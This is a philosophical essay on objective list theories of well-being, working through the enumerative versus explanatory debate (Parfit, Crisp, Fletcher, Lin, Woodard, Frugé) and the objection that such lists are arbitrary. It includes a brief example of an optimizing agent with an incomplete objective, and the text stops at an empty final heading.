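# Enumerative and explanatory objective list theories of well-being

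## Well-being and the two questions a theory of it can answer

Well-being, also called welfare or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. On an objective list theory, certain things, usually several, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Typical examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. Some list theorists offer only an enumerative theory, which identifies the things that are good for us. Others add an explanatory theory of why those things are good for us. Philosophers disagree about whether an enumerative theory is complete without an explanatory one.

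The everyday word "well-being" tends to suggest health. Roger Crisp notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that the philosophical notion is broader. Health may be part of a person's well-being, but hardly anyone thinks it is all of it. "Happiness" can be a misleading substitute because it often means a passing mood, and it would sound odd to ask about a plant's happiness even if some things are good for plants.

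### Good in itself, and good for someone

Some things have merely instrumental value, meaning that they are worth having only for what they lead to. Brad Hooker's examples in *The Elements of Well-Being* are money, medicine and sleep. Self-help books mostly discuss goods of this sort. In *Welfare*, Chris Heathwood (2010) mentions the advice to marry, exercise and stay in touch with friends. He points out that this advice may be sound but doesn't answer the philosophical question, because it concerns the causes of a good life. A full justification of any such advice has to end with something that is good for a person in itself. A basic good is a kind of thing that is good in that way, not as a means to some other good or as a part of one. The same thing can be both a means and a basic good. For example, friends cheer people up and help them move house, but friendship may also be good for people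 in itself.

A theory of well-being is about what is "good for" a person, in the sense of making a life better for the one living it. This is different from what is good overall. Heathwood asks us to suppose that some people deserve to be badly off. The suffering of such a person might then make the world better while making his own life worse. Beauty might also be good even if nobody ever enjoys it, and so good for no one. Well-being differs from moral goodness too, since wicked people sometimes prosper.

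G. E. Moore doubted in 1903 that "good for me" had a distinct meaning. He thought that when I call my pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. Crisp replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Moore assumes, but has to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, but the theories below all assume that "good for" has a distinct meaning.

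### Parfit's three kinds of theory

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the answers into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want to have the good things or avoid the bad ones. This division is still used; the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) opens its survey with the same three families.

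Hedonism usually holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view is old, simple and unified. The best-known objection to it is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and don't know you are in the tank while you are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought you would not plug in for life. His reasons were that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob". He also objected that the machine limits us to a reality no deeper than what people can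 construct.

If hedonism is true, a life on Nozick's experience machine with slightly more pleasure than a real life is better for the person who lives it. Many people cannot believe that. Heathwood reports the hedonist reply that we know we would be upset to discover we were on the machine, and the thought of that upset may distort our judgement of a case in which we never find out. Crisp gives the reply that people who aim straight at pleasure tend to get less of it, so they get more by caring about things like novels and friends for their own sake. A hedonist can therefore explain our attachment to the real thing without granting that it matters in itself. Crisp regards the result as a stand-off and objects to dismissing hedonism after a quick look at Nozick's case. That seems fair, because a refusal to plug in shows that people care about more than experience, and it takes a further argument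 to show that the other things they care about are good for them.

Desire theorists can easily explain Nozick's case. You want to write the novel, not just seem to write it, and in the tank that desire goes unfulfilled. They have more trouble with worthless desires. The standard example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971). Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful deliberation and with full awareness of the relevant facts. He imagined a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, and who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought we would first suspect some neurosis, but that if this really is the man's nature and nobody can change it, then counting grass is good for him.

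Rawls accepted the conclusion, and others turned it into an objection. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make great progress in applied mathematics but still prefers counting blades of grass, and Parfit found it hard to believe that counting would be the better life for him. Hooker adds people who want, for its own sake, a saucer of mud, or to turn on as many radios as possible. He allows that such a person may benefit from the pleasure of thinking that he has got what he wanted, but denies that getting it is in itself a benefit. This distinction makes the point clearer, because Rawls's man enjoys his counting, and his enjoyment makes it harder to judge what the desire alone contributes.

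A desire theorist may answer that only some desires count, such as those a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Heathwood suspects that people who give this answer are "just closet objective list theorists" who decide which desires are ideal by first deciding which things are worth getting.

Objective list theorists say openly that some things are worth getting. Parfit's examples of goods include moral goodness, rational activity, having children and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bads include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty. The standard difficulty is the person who is unmoved by the goods on the list. Heathwood describes a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier doing carpentry for a living and playing softball after work. Those who love him would hardly urge him to go through the motions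 of studying organic chemistry for its own sake, which suggests that doing so would not make his life go better for him.

One response, which Parfit sketched, is to require both that a thing be on the list and that the person want or enjoy it. On this view, knowledge or mutual love is good for someone only when she also strongly wants it, and pleasure in many other kinds of object is worth nothing. This weakens the complaint about the carpenter. But a combined theory still needs a list of things worth wanting, so it doesn't answer the complaint that the list is arbitrary because nobody has said why these items are on it.

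### Crisp's two questions

Parfit's scheme has a fault that matters for that second complaint. Samuel Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, calls its third category an "everything else bin", and Christopher Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, objects that the scheme conflates two questions that Crisp had separated. The enumerative question is which things are good for us, and the explanatory question is what makes them good for us. In an early draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Crisp called the corresponding theories "substantive" and "formal", but the later names are now the usual ones.

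People can agree that pleasure is good for us but disagree about why. They might say that it is good because it is pleasant, because it satisfies a desire, or (Woodard's example) because Dionysus made it so. Guy Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, draws a comparison with ethics, where the Ten Commandments list wrong actions and divine command theory explains what makes an action wrong. Someone could accept that every action on the list is wrong and still reject divine command theory.

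Crisp's example is accomplishment, but friendship works as well. Suppose Ana has a close friend, and several philosophers agree that the friendship makes her life better.

- A desire theorist holds that the friendship is good for Ana because she wants it. Had she never wanted friends, their absence would have cost her nothing.
- A perfectionist holds that what is good for a being is to develop or exercise the capacities central to its nature. If living closely with others is one of those capacities in human beings, friendship is good for Ana because it exercises that capacity, and her wanting it is beside the point.
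- Another philosopher replies that the friendship is good for Ana because it is a friendship, and that nothing lies behind this.

A hedonist would disagree with these three on the enumerative question. She holds that pleasure is the only basic good and that friendship is a means to it. On Heathwood's account, the hedonist therefore concludes that friendship is worthless to the rare person who gets no pleasure from it.

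Each of them cites what philosophers call a good-making property, a feature that makes a thing good for someone. Being pleasant is one candidate, and being a friendship is another. Crisp counts "because it is a friendship" as an explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether it explains anything.

The explanatory question can matter a great deal even where everyone gives the same enumerative answer. A desire theorist and a list theorist may agree that being deceived is bad for people and that people want not to be deceived. But Parfit observes that the desire theorist thinks deception is bad for us because we do not want it, while the list theorist thinks we do not want it because it is bad for us. These explanations have different implications for someone who does not mind being deceived.

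Monism is the view that there is exactly one good-making property, and pluralism the view that there is more than one. The number of good-making properties can differ from the number of goods on a theory's list. A perfectionist might list friendship, knowledge and achievement as basic goods and hold that all three are good because they involve the exercise of human capacities. She is a monist because she recognises only one good-making property. A philosopher who lists only friendship and knowledge, and says that friendship is good because it is friendship and knowledge because it is knowledge, is a pluralist even though the list is shorter.

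Relying on a single property has advantages for monists. It gives their theory a unity that a bare list lacks, and it gives them a way to compare goods. Heathwood asks how the knowledge gained from a newspaper article compares with the extra freedom a driver has each day when speed limits go up. A hedonist can in principle answer by comparing their effects on the driver's pleasure and pain. A pluralist needs some other scale, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about how the two compare.

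### What happens to a good that is missing

One can make progress on the enumerative question without addressing the explanatory one. Hooker imagines two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good, such as significant achievement. If the life with more achievement is better for the person living it, and no difference in pleasure, friendship or anything else accounts for that, then achievement is an element of well-being. He arrives at five elements this way: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He rejects two other candidates, the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life.

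Fletcher's proposed list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. It omits knowledge and autonomy, and its inclusion of virtue conflicts with Hooker's exclusion of the morally good life. So two philosophers in the same tradition have produced lists that cannot both be right and complete. Hooker's test can in principle settle a dispute over a proposed good, provided that people's judgements about the two lives agree, but it doesn't help with a good that nobody has proposed.

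A theory of well-being that leaves out a good is mistaken. Crisp insists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that every good should be on the list, and if someone claims that well-being consists only in friendship and pleasure, proving that knowledge also makes people better off is enough to refute her. But an incomplete list like this may do little harm to a person who uses it as a rough guide, because she will probably notice that her life lacks knowledge and revise the list.

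It is different for an optimizer, an agent (such as a powerful AI system) that searches widely for the outcome that scores highest on a stated objective. Suppose the objective is the sum of friendship and pleasure, but knowledge is also a basic good. In one available outcome, people have 10 units of friendship, 10 of pleasure and 50 of knowledge. In another, they have 10 of friendship, 11 of pleasure and no knowledge. The first scores 20 and the second 21, so the optimizer chooses the second. It would preserve knowledge insofar as knowledge helps people make friends or enjoy themselves, but it would give up the rest for any increase in the total of friendship and pleasure, however small. A wider search is more likely to find such a trade.

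A true principle might do better here. If some further property makes friendship and pleasure good for people, and knowledge has that property too, then an agent whose objective was the principle could work out that knowledge counts, even though nobody had written it down. This would be a practical reason to want an answer to the explanatory question, besides the wish for a tidy theory.

It is far from obvious that any principle can identify the goods missing from a list. A true principle might be too vague to point to any new good, or might do so only for someone who already knew what was good. A false principle would be worse than an incomplete list if it led the agent to give up goods that the list correctly included. A principle that traces every good to one property also looks like monism, so it may be open to the kind of objection that Nozick's tank poses for hedonism. We therefore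 need to find out whether an explanation of the goods on a list could supply the missing ones, and what a list theorist would have to give up to get such an explanation.

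## What a list explains and what it leaves unexplained

Philosophers disagree about whether "because it is a friendship" explains why a friendship is good for someone, partly because they want different things from an explanation. Fletcher thinks an objective list does not explain why anything is good for us. He classifies objective list theories as enumerative, along with hedonism, because both give an informative list of the things that make a life better, though the hedonist's list has only one item. He classifies the desire theory as explanatory because it states the condition under which something is good for a person, which is that it fulfils one of her desires. We then have to find out what she desires.

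### Fletcher's division of theories

Fletcher defends grouping hedonism with the lists, even though pleasure seems to depend on a person's attitudes in a way that knowledge does not. He gives the example of an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear that it will corrupt his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to count it as good for him, although he doesn't want it. A list theorist would say the same about knowledge for someone who doesn't want it.

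Some philosophers think that a pleasure is a sensation together with a desire for that sensation. Fletcher argues that this would not set hedonism apart either. The ascetic would have the sensation, a desire for it, and a further desire to be rid of both, and the hedonist would still count the pleasure as good for him. Items on an objective list can involve attitudes in the same way. Ana's close friendship makes her life better, and she could not have it without feeling affection for her friend. But a list theorist can accept that affection is part of friendship and still deny that Ana's wanting the friendship is what makes it good for her.

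An obvious objection to Fletcher's treatment of the desire theory is that one can write that theory as a list too: the things that are good for Ana are all and only the things that fulfil her desires. Fletcher calls such a list "a spare wheel". It tells us nothing new if we already know that whatever is good for Ana is good because it fulfils one of her desires. If we also knew that Ana desires only knowledge, we could conclude that only knowledge is good for her, but we would learn this from the claim about her desires and not from the list.

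He supports the division by comparing the Ten Commandments with divine command theory. Nobody finds it helpful to treat divine command theory as one more list of wrong actions, and he sees no more reason to treat the desire theory as a list of goods. He also points to desire theories of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something because it would fulfil one of her desires. Their defenders use them to explain why people have reasons, and don't try to list the reasons. A philosopher can both list and explain, as Aristotle does when he lists the constituents of a good human life and ties them to the human function.

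Fletcher also argues, more importantly for list theorists, that it is possible to answer the enumerative question while denying that the explanatory question has an answer. A hedonist might hold that only pleasure is good for people and that this is a fundamental fact. She would deny that pleasure is good because it fulfils desires, because it fulfils the human function, or for any other non-trivial reason. Her position seems coherent, and someone with several items on her list could take the same position about each of them.

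### Lin's reply

Woodard agrees with Fletcher that the two questions are distinct but doubts that a desire theory answers only the explanatory one. "Whatever Smith desires" does identify the things Smith desires, though not very informatively. Someone could accept that enumeration but give an unexpected explanation of it, for instance that Smith is by nature autonomous, and that a being like her realises its nature when it forms desires and gets what it wants. The list would then no longer be redundant, because the explanation that goes with it isn't the desire theorist's.

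Eden Lin went further in 2017 and argued that hedonism, the desire theory and the objective list theory all both enumerate and explain. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, accepts the argument and quotes its central claim that each kind of theorist lists a certain number of good-making properties and uses them to explain why certain facts, and not others, are basically good for a person.

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, for example, Lin states hedonism as the view that a thing is basically good for you if and only if, and because, it is a pleasure that you experience. The words "if and only if" make this an enumeration, and "because" makes it an explanation. The other theories fit the same form.

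- **Desire theory:** a thing is basically good for you if and only if, and because, you desire it.
- **A list of friendship and knowledge:** a thing is basically good for you if and only if it is a friendship or a piece of knowledge of yours. A friendship is good for you because it is a friendship, and a piece of knowledge because it is knowledge.

A hedonist has to explain why pleasures are good for people, as well as claim that they are. Suppose that everyone alive happened to desire pleasure and nothing else. A desire theorist would then agree with the hedonist that all and only pleasures are good for these people. Their theories would still differ, and they would disagree about whether pleasure is good for someone like Fletcher's ascetic, who doesn't desire it, once such a person was born. If hedonism only listed what is good for people, it would be hard to say what the two disagreed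 about before then.

Fletcher and Lin disagree partly because they want different kinds of list. Fletcher wants the list to name things, and he is right that nobody can list what Ana desires without studying her. Lin wants it to name good-making properties, and the desire theorist's list has only one, being desired, however many things Ana wants. Lin's distinction between monism and pluralism also relies on explanations. According to *Monism and pluralism* (Lin 2015), a monist is someone who explains every basic good in the same way. A list theorist could hardly be a pluralist by this test if her list explained nothing.

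Lin's case gets some support from a remark of Woodard's about the words on these lists. It sounds more natural to say that particular friendships are good for Ana than that friendship is. Woodard suggests that we may write "friendship" on the list because we have already run the enumerative and explanatory questions together, though he also mentions an innocent reason, that one word is shorter than a list of all of someone's friendships. But the general word also covers cases that such a list leaves out. A list of Ana's actual friends would give us no reason to expect that a new friend would be good for her, and a stranger could learn nothing from it about what is good for him. "Friendship" covers both cases because it names a feature that is supposed to make each friendship good for the person who has it.

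### Four types of explanation, and one for each good

Woodard classifies enumerative and explanatory theories separately. He sorts enumerative theories by whether they hold that only a person's experiences can be part of her well-being, and whether they hold that only the satisfaction of desires suitably related to hers can be. A typical list theory rejects both requirements, while a standard desire theory rejects only the first. Woodard also leaves room for nihilism, the view that nothing is good for anyone, and for variabilism, the view that the goods differ between individuals or species.

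He sorts explanatory theories into four types, and we can apply each of them to Ana.

| Type | What explains why a thing is good for someone | Ana's friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Her attitudes alone | It is good for her because she wants it |
| Objective | An objective value, perhaps together with other things | It is good for her because friendship is objectively valuable |
| Naturalist | Neither an objective value nor her attitudes alone | It is good for her because human beings function well when they have friends |
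| No answer | Nothing that is true, general and informative | It is good for her, but no general account explains why |

Any of these explanations can go with any answer to the enumerative question, so Woodard counts at least sixteen combinations. He defines "subjective" more strictly than L. W. Sumner, who applied the word to every theory on which something is part of a person's well-being only if she has a favourable attitude to it. Woodard points out that this includes theories on which the thing must also merit her attitude by being objectively valuable. Such theories would not help the many people who prefer subjective theories because they doubt that there are objective values.

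The word "objective" also has a narrower meaning here than in "objective list theory". A list theorist can give a naturalist explanation, or none, and the items on her list will still be good for people whatever their attitudes. Subjective explanations are the only type she can't accept.

Woodard cites T. M. Scanlon as an example of the "no answer" position. In 1993 Scanlon wrote that the most plausible theory of this sort would consist of claims that various things make a life better, each defended with reasons that might differ from case to case. He thought it unlikely that all good things share a good-making property. If they don't, there is no general theory of goodness between a purely formal definition, such as that a good thing has the properties it is rational to want in a thing of its kind, and the many separate arguments about particular goods. Woodard compares this to the view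 of some intuitionists in ethics, who think it is a mistake to expect an informative explanation of why we have the duties we do.

Woodard's heading "no answer" is slightly misleading for Scanlon's view, since Scanlon expects to give reasons for each good and denies only that one account will cover them all. Fletcher's hedonist explains much less, because she recognizes only one good and thinks that nothing accounts for it. Both views fall under the heading because neither has an answer that is both general and informative.

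Dos Santos (2015) tries to supply the separate reasons in *Objective List Theory of Well-Being as an Explanatory Theory*. On his reading, Crisp and Fletcher think that a list can't explain because its items share no good-making property. He replies that a list explains as long as each item has a good-making property of its own. This seems right. A coroner who finds that one man drowned and another fell off a roof has explained both deaths, even though the causes differ.

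He lists six goods and the property that makes each one good. Autonomy is good because it involves self-government, affective relationships because they involve reciprocal love, and knowledge because it involves justified beliefs about truths. Meaningful achievements are good because they fulfil a rational plan of life, self-respect because it maintains a person's dignity, and pleasure because it is pleasant. He borrows part of his method from Christopher Rice, who asks people which things contribute to well-being because of their objective features and not because anyone has a favourable attitude to them.

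Some of these explanations are better than others. "Reciprocal love" explains more than "relationship" does. It implies that a son who doesn't love his parents gets no direct benefit from being related to them, and that a loving relationship can benefit someone even while it is hard and painful. Dos Santos is willing to count a relationship with an animal as reciprocal love, if the animal can love.

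His account of achievement is less informative. To exclude the man who spends his life writing out every number from zero to a trillion, he says that a rational plan aims at worthwhile objectives. But we wanted the explanation to tell us, in part, which objectives are worthwhile. His account of pleasure has a different problem. He denies that the pleasure of continual cocaine use has value, because it brings serious long-term losses. But those losses show only that the pleasure is bad for the user on balance, and it might still have been good in itself while it lasted. If its source does deprive it of value, pleasantness is not enough to make a pleasure good.

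Dos Santos also thinks that a property like reciprocal love explains why a thing is good but not how it benefits anyone. Writing a novel would not benefit him, he says, if he had no interest in writing one. He therefore adds the condition that the person must, while rational and informed, have a favourable attitude towards getting the thing. This brings him close to the combined theory that Parfit sketched. But the condition only narrows down who benefits from reciprocal love. It doesn't explain why reciprocal love benefits anyone when reciprocal fear, for example, does not.

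### What makes friendship beneficial

We can separate three claims about Ana.

1. This friendship is good for Ana.
2. It is good for her because it is a friendship.
3. Something makes friendship the kind of thing that benefits her.

Lin and Fletcher ask for explanations of different claims. Lin counts hedonism as explanatory because hedonists can say that a particular evening is good for Ana because it is pleasant. Fletcher does not, because hedonists may have no account of why pleasure benefits people. Yet he counts desire theories as explanatory because desire theorists can say that a particular thing is good for Ana because she desires it. That is the same sort of answer as the hedonist's, and desire theorists may be no more able than hedonists to say why getting what one desires is beneficial. So Lin is right that these theories are on a par. Fletcher is right that there is a further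 question, and that a hedonist or list theorist can decline to answer it.

Prinzing compares explaining why something benefits us by pointing to a list with explaining why a liquid boils at 100°C by saying that it is water and that water boils at 100°C. This explains something, but he thinks it would be much less informative if nobody knew why water boils at that temperature. He proposes that human nature explains why pleasantness or friendship benefits us. The comparison also gives list theorists some support, because someone who knows only that the liquid is water already knows that other samples of water will boil at the same temperature, and people relied on that knowledge long before chemists could explain it.

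In *Structuring Wellbeing*, Frugé explains more exactly what we are asking when we ask why friendship is beneficial. He begins with the idea that one thing can ground another, meaning that the second holds in virtue of the first without being caused by it. If friendship is a basic good, Ana's friendship grounds an improvement in her life. But we can also ask what makes friendship ground this improvement, and Frugé calls the answer a connection.

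One of his examples is a building more than six storeys tall in a place where the law allows no more than five. The building's height grounds its illegality, and the law connects the two. The same building would be legal somewhere without that law. In another example, shaped clay grounds a statue, and it does so because the sculptor intended to make the clay into a statue.

In general, b connection-depends on c if and only if, for some a, c grounds the fact that a grounds b. In the building example, a is the building's height, b is its illegality, and c is the law. In Ana's case, a is her friendship, b is the benefit to her, and c is whatever makes friendship beneficial. A connection can be in place when the ground is absent. The town may have its law before anyone has built a tower, and Frugé thinks that friendship can be the kind of thing that improves a person's life before she has made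 any friends.

Gideon Rosen, whom Frugé cites for the building example, instead treats the law as a further ground, so the height and the law together make the building illegal. If that is the better description, then "because it is a friendship" may be only part of what makes Ana's friendship good for her, as "because it is tall" is only part of what makes the building illegal. The list theorist's position is much the same either way. She has said that Ana's friendship is good for her because it is a friendship, and we can still ask whether anything plays the role that the law plays for the building.

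Frugé's distinction clears up an ambiguity in the explanatory question. Woodard's possible explanations of why pleasure is good for us included its pleasantness and the will of Dionysus. He offers them as alternatives, but both could be true. If Dionysus had decreed that pleasant things benefit people, a pleasant evening would be good for Ana because it is pleasant, and its pleasantness would benefit her because of the decree. Partly for this reason, it is better to apply the distinction between enumerating and explaining to parts of a theory than to whole theories. Frugé also recommends this, and cites Lin for the point that most theories combine the two.

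According to Frugé, hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all leave open what connects a good to the person it benefits. Even a desire theorist might think it a brute normative law that fulfilled desires benefit people, including people who don't care whether their desires are fulfilled. Frugé himself thinks the connection is always the person's own valuing. When knowledge is good for Ana, the good is the knowledge itself and not the satisfaction of some attitude, but it is good for her only because she values it. He can therefore accept any item a list theorist might propose, provided that the person values it.

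Frugé and the list theorist could therefore agree that Ana's friendship is good for her and that it is good because it is a friendship. They would disagree about whether it would stay good for her if she stopped valuing it. Suppose Ana joins a religious order that teaches detachment. She is as fond of her friend as ever, but she no longer values friendship as part of her life, and this isn't due to any false belief or failure of reasoning. Frugé would say that the friendship no longer benefits her, whereas an objective list theorist has to say that it still does. The list theorist therefore can't say that a person's own attitudes make the items on the list good for her, because then whether they were good for her would depend on those attitudes.

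A list theorist can still appeal to a brute normative law, but it is hard to see how much it would add. The height law explains why a tall building is illegal partly because the law is something more than the illegality of tall buildings. A legislature passed it and could repeal it. A brute law that friendship benefits people would have no such source. A list theorist who believes in this law seems to differ very little from one who thinks that friendship benefits people and that nothing makes it so.

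The connection might also differ from one good to another. Sumner distinguished the sources of well-being, which may be many, from its nature, which he required to be the same for every source and every subject. Frugé objects that this rules out some theories by definition, such as the hybrid theory of Steven Wall and David Sobel, on which some things are good for a person objectively and others are good for her because of her attitudes. Frugé thinks there is only one kind of connection, but he argues for this instead of building it into the definition.

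If we read each entry as the name of a good-making property, a bare list can explain that something is good for someone because it is a friendship. It leaves open what makes friendship beneficial, and even whether anything does. A list theorist can be silent about that or hold, like Fletcher's hedonist, that there is nothing to find. The second position needs an argument, because the list is equally compatible with a connection that nobody has identified. She is like a building inspector who knows that one house is illegal because of its height and another because it is too close to the river, but who hasn't read the building code and so doesn't know whether it also forbids thatched roofs.

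## The charge that a list is arbitrary

In *Well-being and death* (2009), Ben Bradley asks list theorists what the goods on their list have in common, and what principle yields these goods and no others. He can ask this about any list, so a list theorist can't avoid the questions by choosing her items more carefully. Bradley is a hedonist, who holds that pleasure, and not achievement or the satisfaction of desire, makes a life go well. Hedonists can also argue that their theory is simpler. They need one good-making property where a list theorist needs several, and if two theories do equally well otherwise, we usually prefer the simpler one.

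Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, presents the objection effectively as a dilemma. Suppose someone lists accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations (roughly James Griffin's list) but leaves off virtue and self-respect. If nothing explains why only these five belong, the theory lacks an explanation that most people would expect. If something does explain it, that is presumably a criterion that all five meet, and meeting it would be the one thing that makes them good, so the pluralist would have become a monist.

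At least four complaints run together in the word "arbitrary".

1. The items have no feature in common.
2. No rule determines what goes on the list and what stays off it.
3. The theory contains too many facts that nothing explains.
4. We have no reliable way of finding out what belongs on the list.

A list can be open to some of these and not others. For example, a naturalist who lists the birds of an island after seeing each species has excellent evidence for every entry, even if she knows of no rule that determines which species live there. Her list is not arbitrary in the sense of being made up, but it does not explain why the island has those species and not others.

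### What the goods have in common

All the goods on a list share some feature. Friendship and knowledge, for example, share the feature of being either friendship or knowledge. Heathwood discusses such features because they might seem to make every pluralist a monist. He answers by asking what makes a particular thing good. On a theory that lists pleasure and knowledge, his enjoyment of his morning coffee is good because it is a pleasure. It would be odd to say that it is good because it is either a pleasure or a piece of knowledge, since mentioning knowledge adds nothing to the explanation.

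Fletcher's list is a less contrived example. He argues that each of his six goods (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) has some favourable attitude as a necessary part. A person who achieves something, for example, must have been aiming at it. This is his answer to Peter Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to imagine that he might be indifferent to it. The six goods therefore share a feature that matters to the debate. But this feature doesn't exclude other things from the list, since the man who counts blades of grass also has a favourable attitude to his counting. Nor does it make the six items good, because Fletcher doesn't think that wanting something is enough to make it good for you. The attitudes are only parts of the states that benefit us.

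The complaint must be that the items on the list share no good-making property, which is what a pluralist believes. Rice (2013) argues in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* that there is no conceptual reason to prefer monism. Reichlin (2025) reports in *The Desirability of the Good* that Rice thinks the demand for a common good-maker "begs the question against pluralistic theories". Reichlin also cites Andrew Moore, who held that "each good is its own good-maker".

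Rice seems right about this. The idea of benefiting someone doesn't require that all beneficial things benefit people because of the same property. A chess player can win by checkmate, or because her opponent resigns, or because his clock runs out. The only feature that makes each of these events a win is that the rules count it as one. In chess, though, we can also ask who wrote the rules and why.

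### Whether there has to be a rule

A list theorist doesn't think that anybody wrote the rules of well-being, so she can't ask an author why an item is on the list. In his earlier survey, Heathwood thought that a criterion for inclusion would be the most satisfying answer to the challenge and that philosophers should try to find one. He also thought we should be open to the possibility that there are several basic human goods and no overarching principle behind them. Given that possibility, someone who has looked for a principle without success doesn't have to give up her list, though the possibility alone is no reason to believe that there is no principle.

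The word "arbitrary" can make the lack of a rule sound worse than it is. A couple who draw up a wedding list without a rule may well be inviting people on a whim, because it is up to them who comes. But a list theorist holds that it isn't up to her what is good for people. If she includes friendship because she has good grounds for thinking it benefits people, she hasn't included it on a whim, even if she can't state a rule that also covers achievement.

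Finding a rule probably wouldn't turn the pluralist into a monist, either. Heathwood holds that a rule would identify the one thing that makes the goods good, but it might do at least two other things. It might only help us decide what to put on the list. The rule "include whatever makes a difference between two otherwise similar lives" could lead someone to list friendship without being what makes friendship good. Or a rule might explain why friendship is a good-making property without replacing it as one, as a law limiting height explains why being tall makes a building illegal. It is harder to say whether a pluralist could accept one such explanation for all her goods and still be a pluralist in any interesting sense.

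If the list theorist finds no rule, she is left with several separate, unexplained facts, such as that friendship is good for people and that achievement is good for people. Whether this is a problem depends on how bad it is for a theory to have several unexplained facts, and in particular on whether that is worse than having one.

### Six unexplained facts against one

Simplicity can mean several things, and on one reading it gives hedonists no advantage. In a short blog post, *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare*, Richard Chappell (2021) asks whether hedonists should think it more likely that the world contains few pleasures, since it would then contain fewer valuable things. Presumably they should not, because once we accept that a type of thing exists, we may not need to worry about how many instances it has. Chappell thinks pluralists can say the same about value. Everyone in the debate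 already believes in friendships, pleasures and pieces of knowledge, and in the property of being good for someone. They disagree only about which things have that property, so the hedonist's world contains no fewer kinds of thing than the pluralist's.

This looks correct as far as it goes, but several commenters on the post doubted that anyone had been worried about the number of kinds of good. One of them described a long, mixed list that included pleasure, knowledge, friends, family and artistic achievement. Why should such different things all make a life go better? A pluralist can reply that they just do, but then she has to accept what the commenter called a "suspicious amount" of bruteness, meaning facts that nothing explains. A desire theorist can instead say that friends, art and pleasure are all good for us because we want them. Chappell agreed that this reading made better sense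 of the objection.

The pluralist can also reply that desire theories may face the same charge. A desire theorist who wants her theory to pick out roughly the things on a plausible list will probably have to appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed and thinking clearly. If she has no good explanation of why those conditions matter rather than others, her theory relies on brute facts too, and they are just less visible because they are inside her definition of an ideal desire.

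Fletcher applies this kind of reply to every theory. It isn't clear what a hedonist could say, beyond something trivial, to explain why pleasure and only pleasure is good for people. A desire theorist has the same difficulty explaining why desiring a thing makes it good for you, and so does a perfectionist. "All explanation stops somewhere", Fletcher writes, so a list isn't troublingly arbitrary merely because nothing further justifies its items. Heathwood thinks monists face their own version of the question, "Why this one good?", and that the argument for monism fails if it is as reasonable to demand an explanation from them as from pluralists.

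Suppose there are only seven candidate goods, Fletcher's six and knowledge. A hedonist accepts one of them and Fletcher accepts six. If every acceptance and rejection needs an explanation, both have seven to explain, and Fletcher's reply succeeds. His claim that there is no seventh good isn't a special burden either, since the hedonist makes the bolder claim that there is no second.

But accepting an item may call for more explanation than rejecting one. Nobody feels a need to explain why a saucer of mud isn't good in itself for anyone, since most things aren't. A hedonist only has to explain why friendship seems good in itself when, on her view, it isn't. She can answer that people tend to attribute intrinsic value to things that reliably bring them something else of value, and friends reliably bring pleasure. If this answer works for all six of her rejections, she is left with one brute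 fact, that pleasure is good for people. Fletcher can explain his single rejection too, as we will see, but he is still left with six brute facts. On this way of counting he is worse off. It doesn't help him that every explanation stops somewhere, because the hedonist's objection is about how much his leaves unexplained.

Fletcher accepts that more explanatory depth is better, other things being equal, but replies that other things aren't equal. The desire theory, for example, has more depth than a list but counts too many things as good for us. Heathwood points out that this sort of reply concedes that brute facts count against a theory, since the pluralist is saying that hers makes up for them by fitting our judgements about particular lives. He concludes that the argument from explanation would then be successful, though not decisive.

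Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory*, would say that six brute facts don't count for much against a list. He agrees that a theory should unify its values as far as it can, but not at the expense of intuitive credibility, and he sees no reason why the facts about value must fit "some pre-conceived ideal of austerity". Simplicity also can't have unlimited weight here, or we would have to prefer nihilism, the view that nothing is good for anyone, to hedonism. Nihilism has no brute facts about what is good for people, and hedonism has one. Hedonists reject nihilism anyway, because it is so hard to believe that pleasure does nobody any good. That is a judgement about a particular good, and once hedonists rely on it, they can't refuse on principle to consider similar judgements about friendship or achievement. They can still argue that the judgement about pleasure is more secure.

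This leaves the pluralist at some disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on how long and how mixed her list is and on how confident we are of each item. A list of sixty unrelated goods would be much harder to accept than a list of six. She could make her position safer by not claiming that her list is complete. She would then not have to defend the claim that there are no other goods, but she would no longer fully answer the question of which things are good for us. Reichlin, whose list has six goods, takes this option and allows that new circumstances of human life may suggest further ones. Or the pluralist could claim that her list is complete and treat that claim as the naturalist treats "there are no other birds on this island", as a report on how the search has gone so far. We could then trust the claim to the extent that we trust the search.

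### Fletcher's two tests

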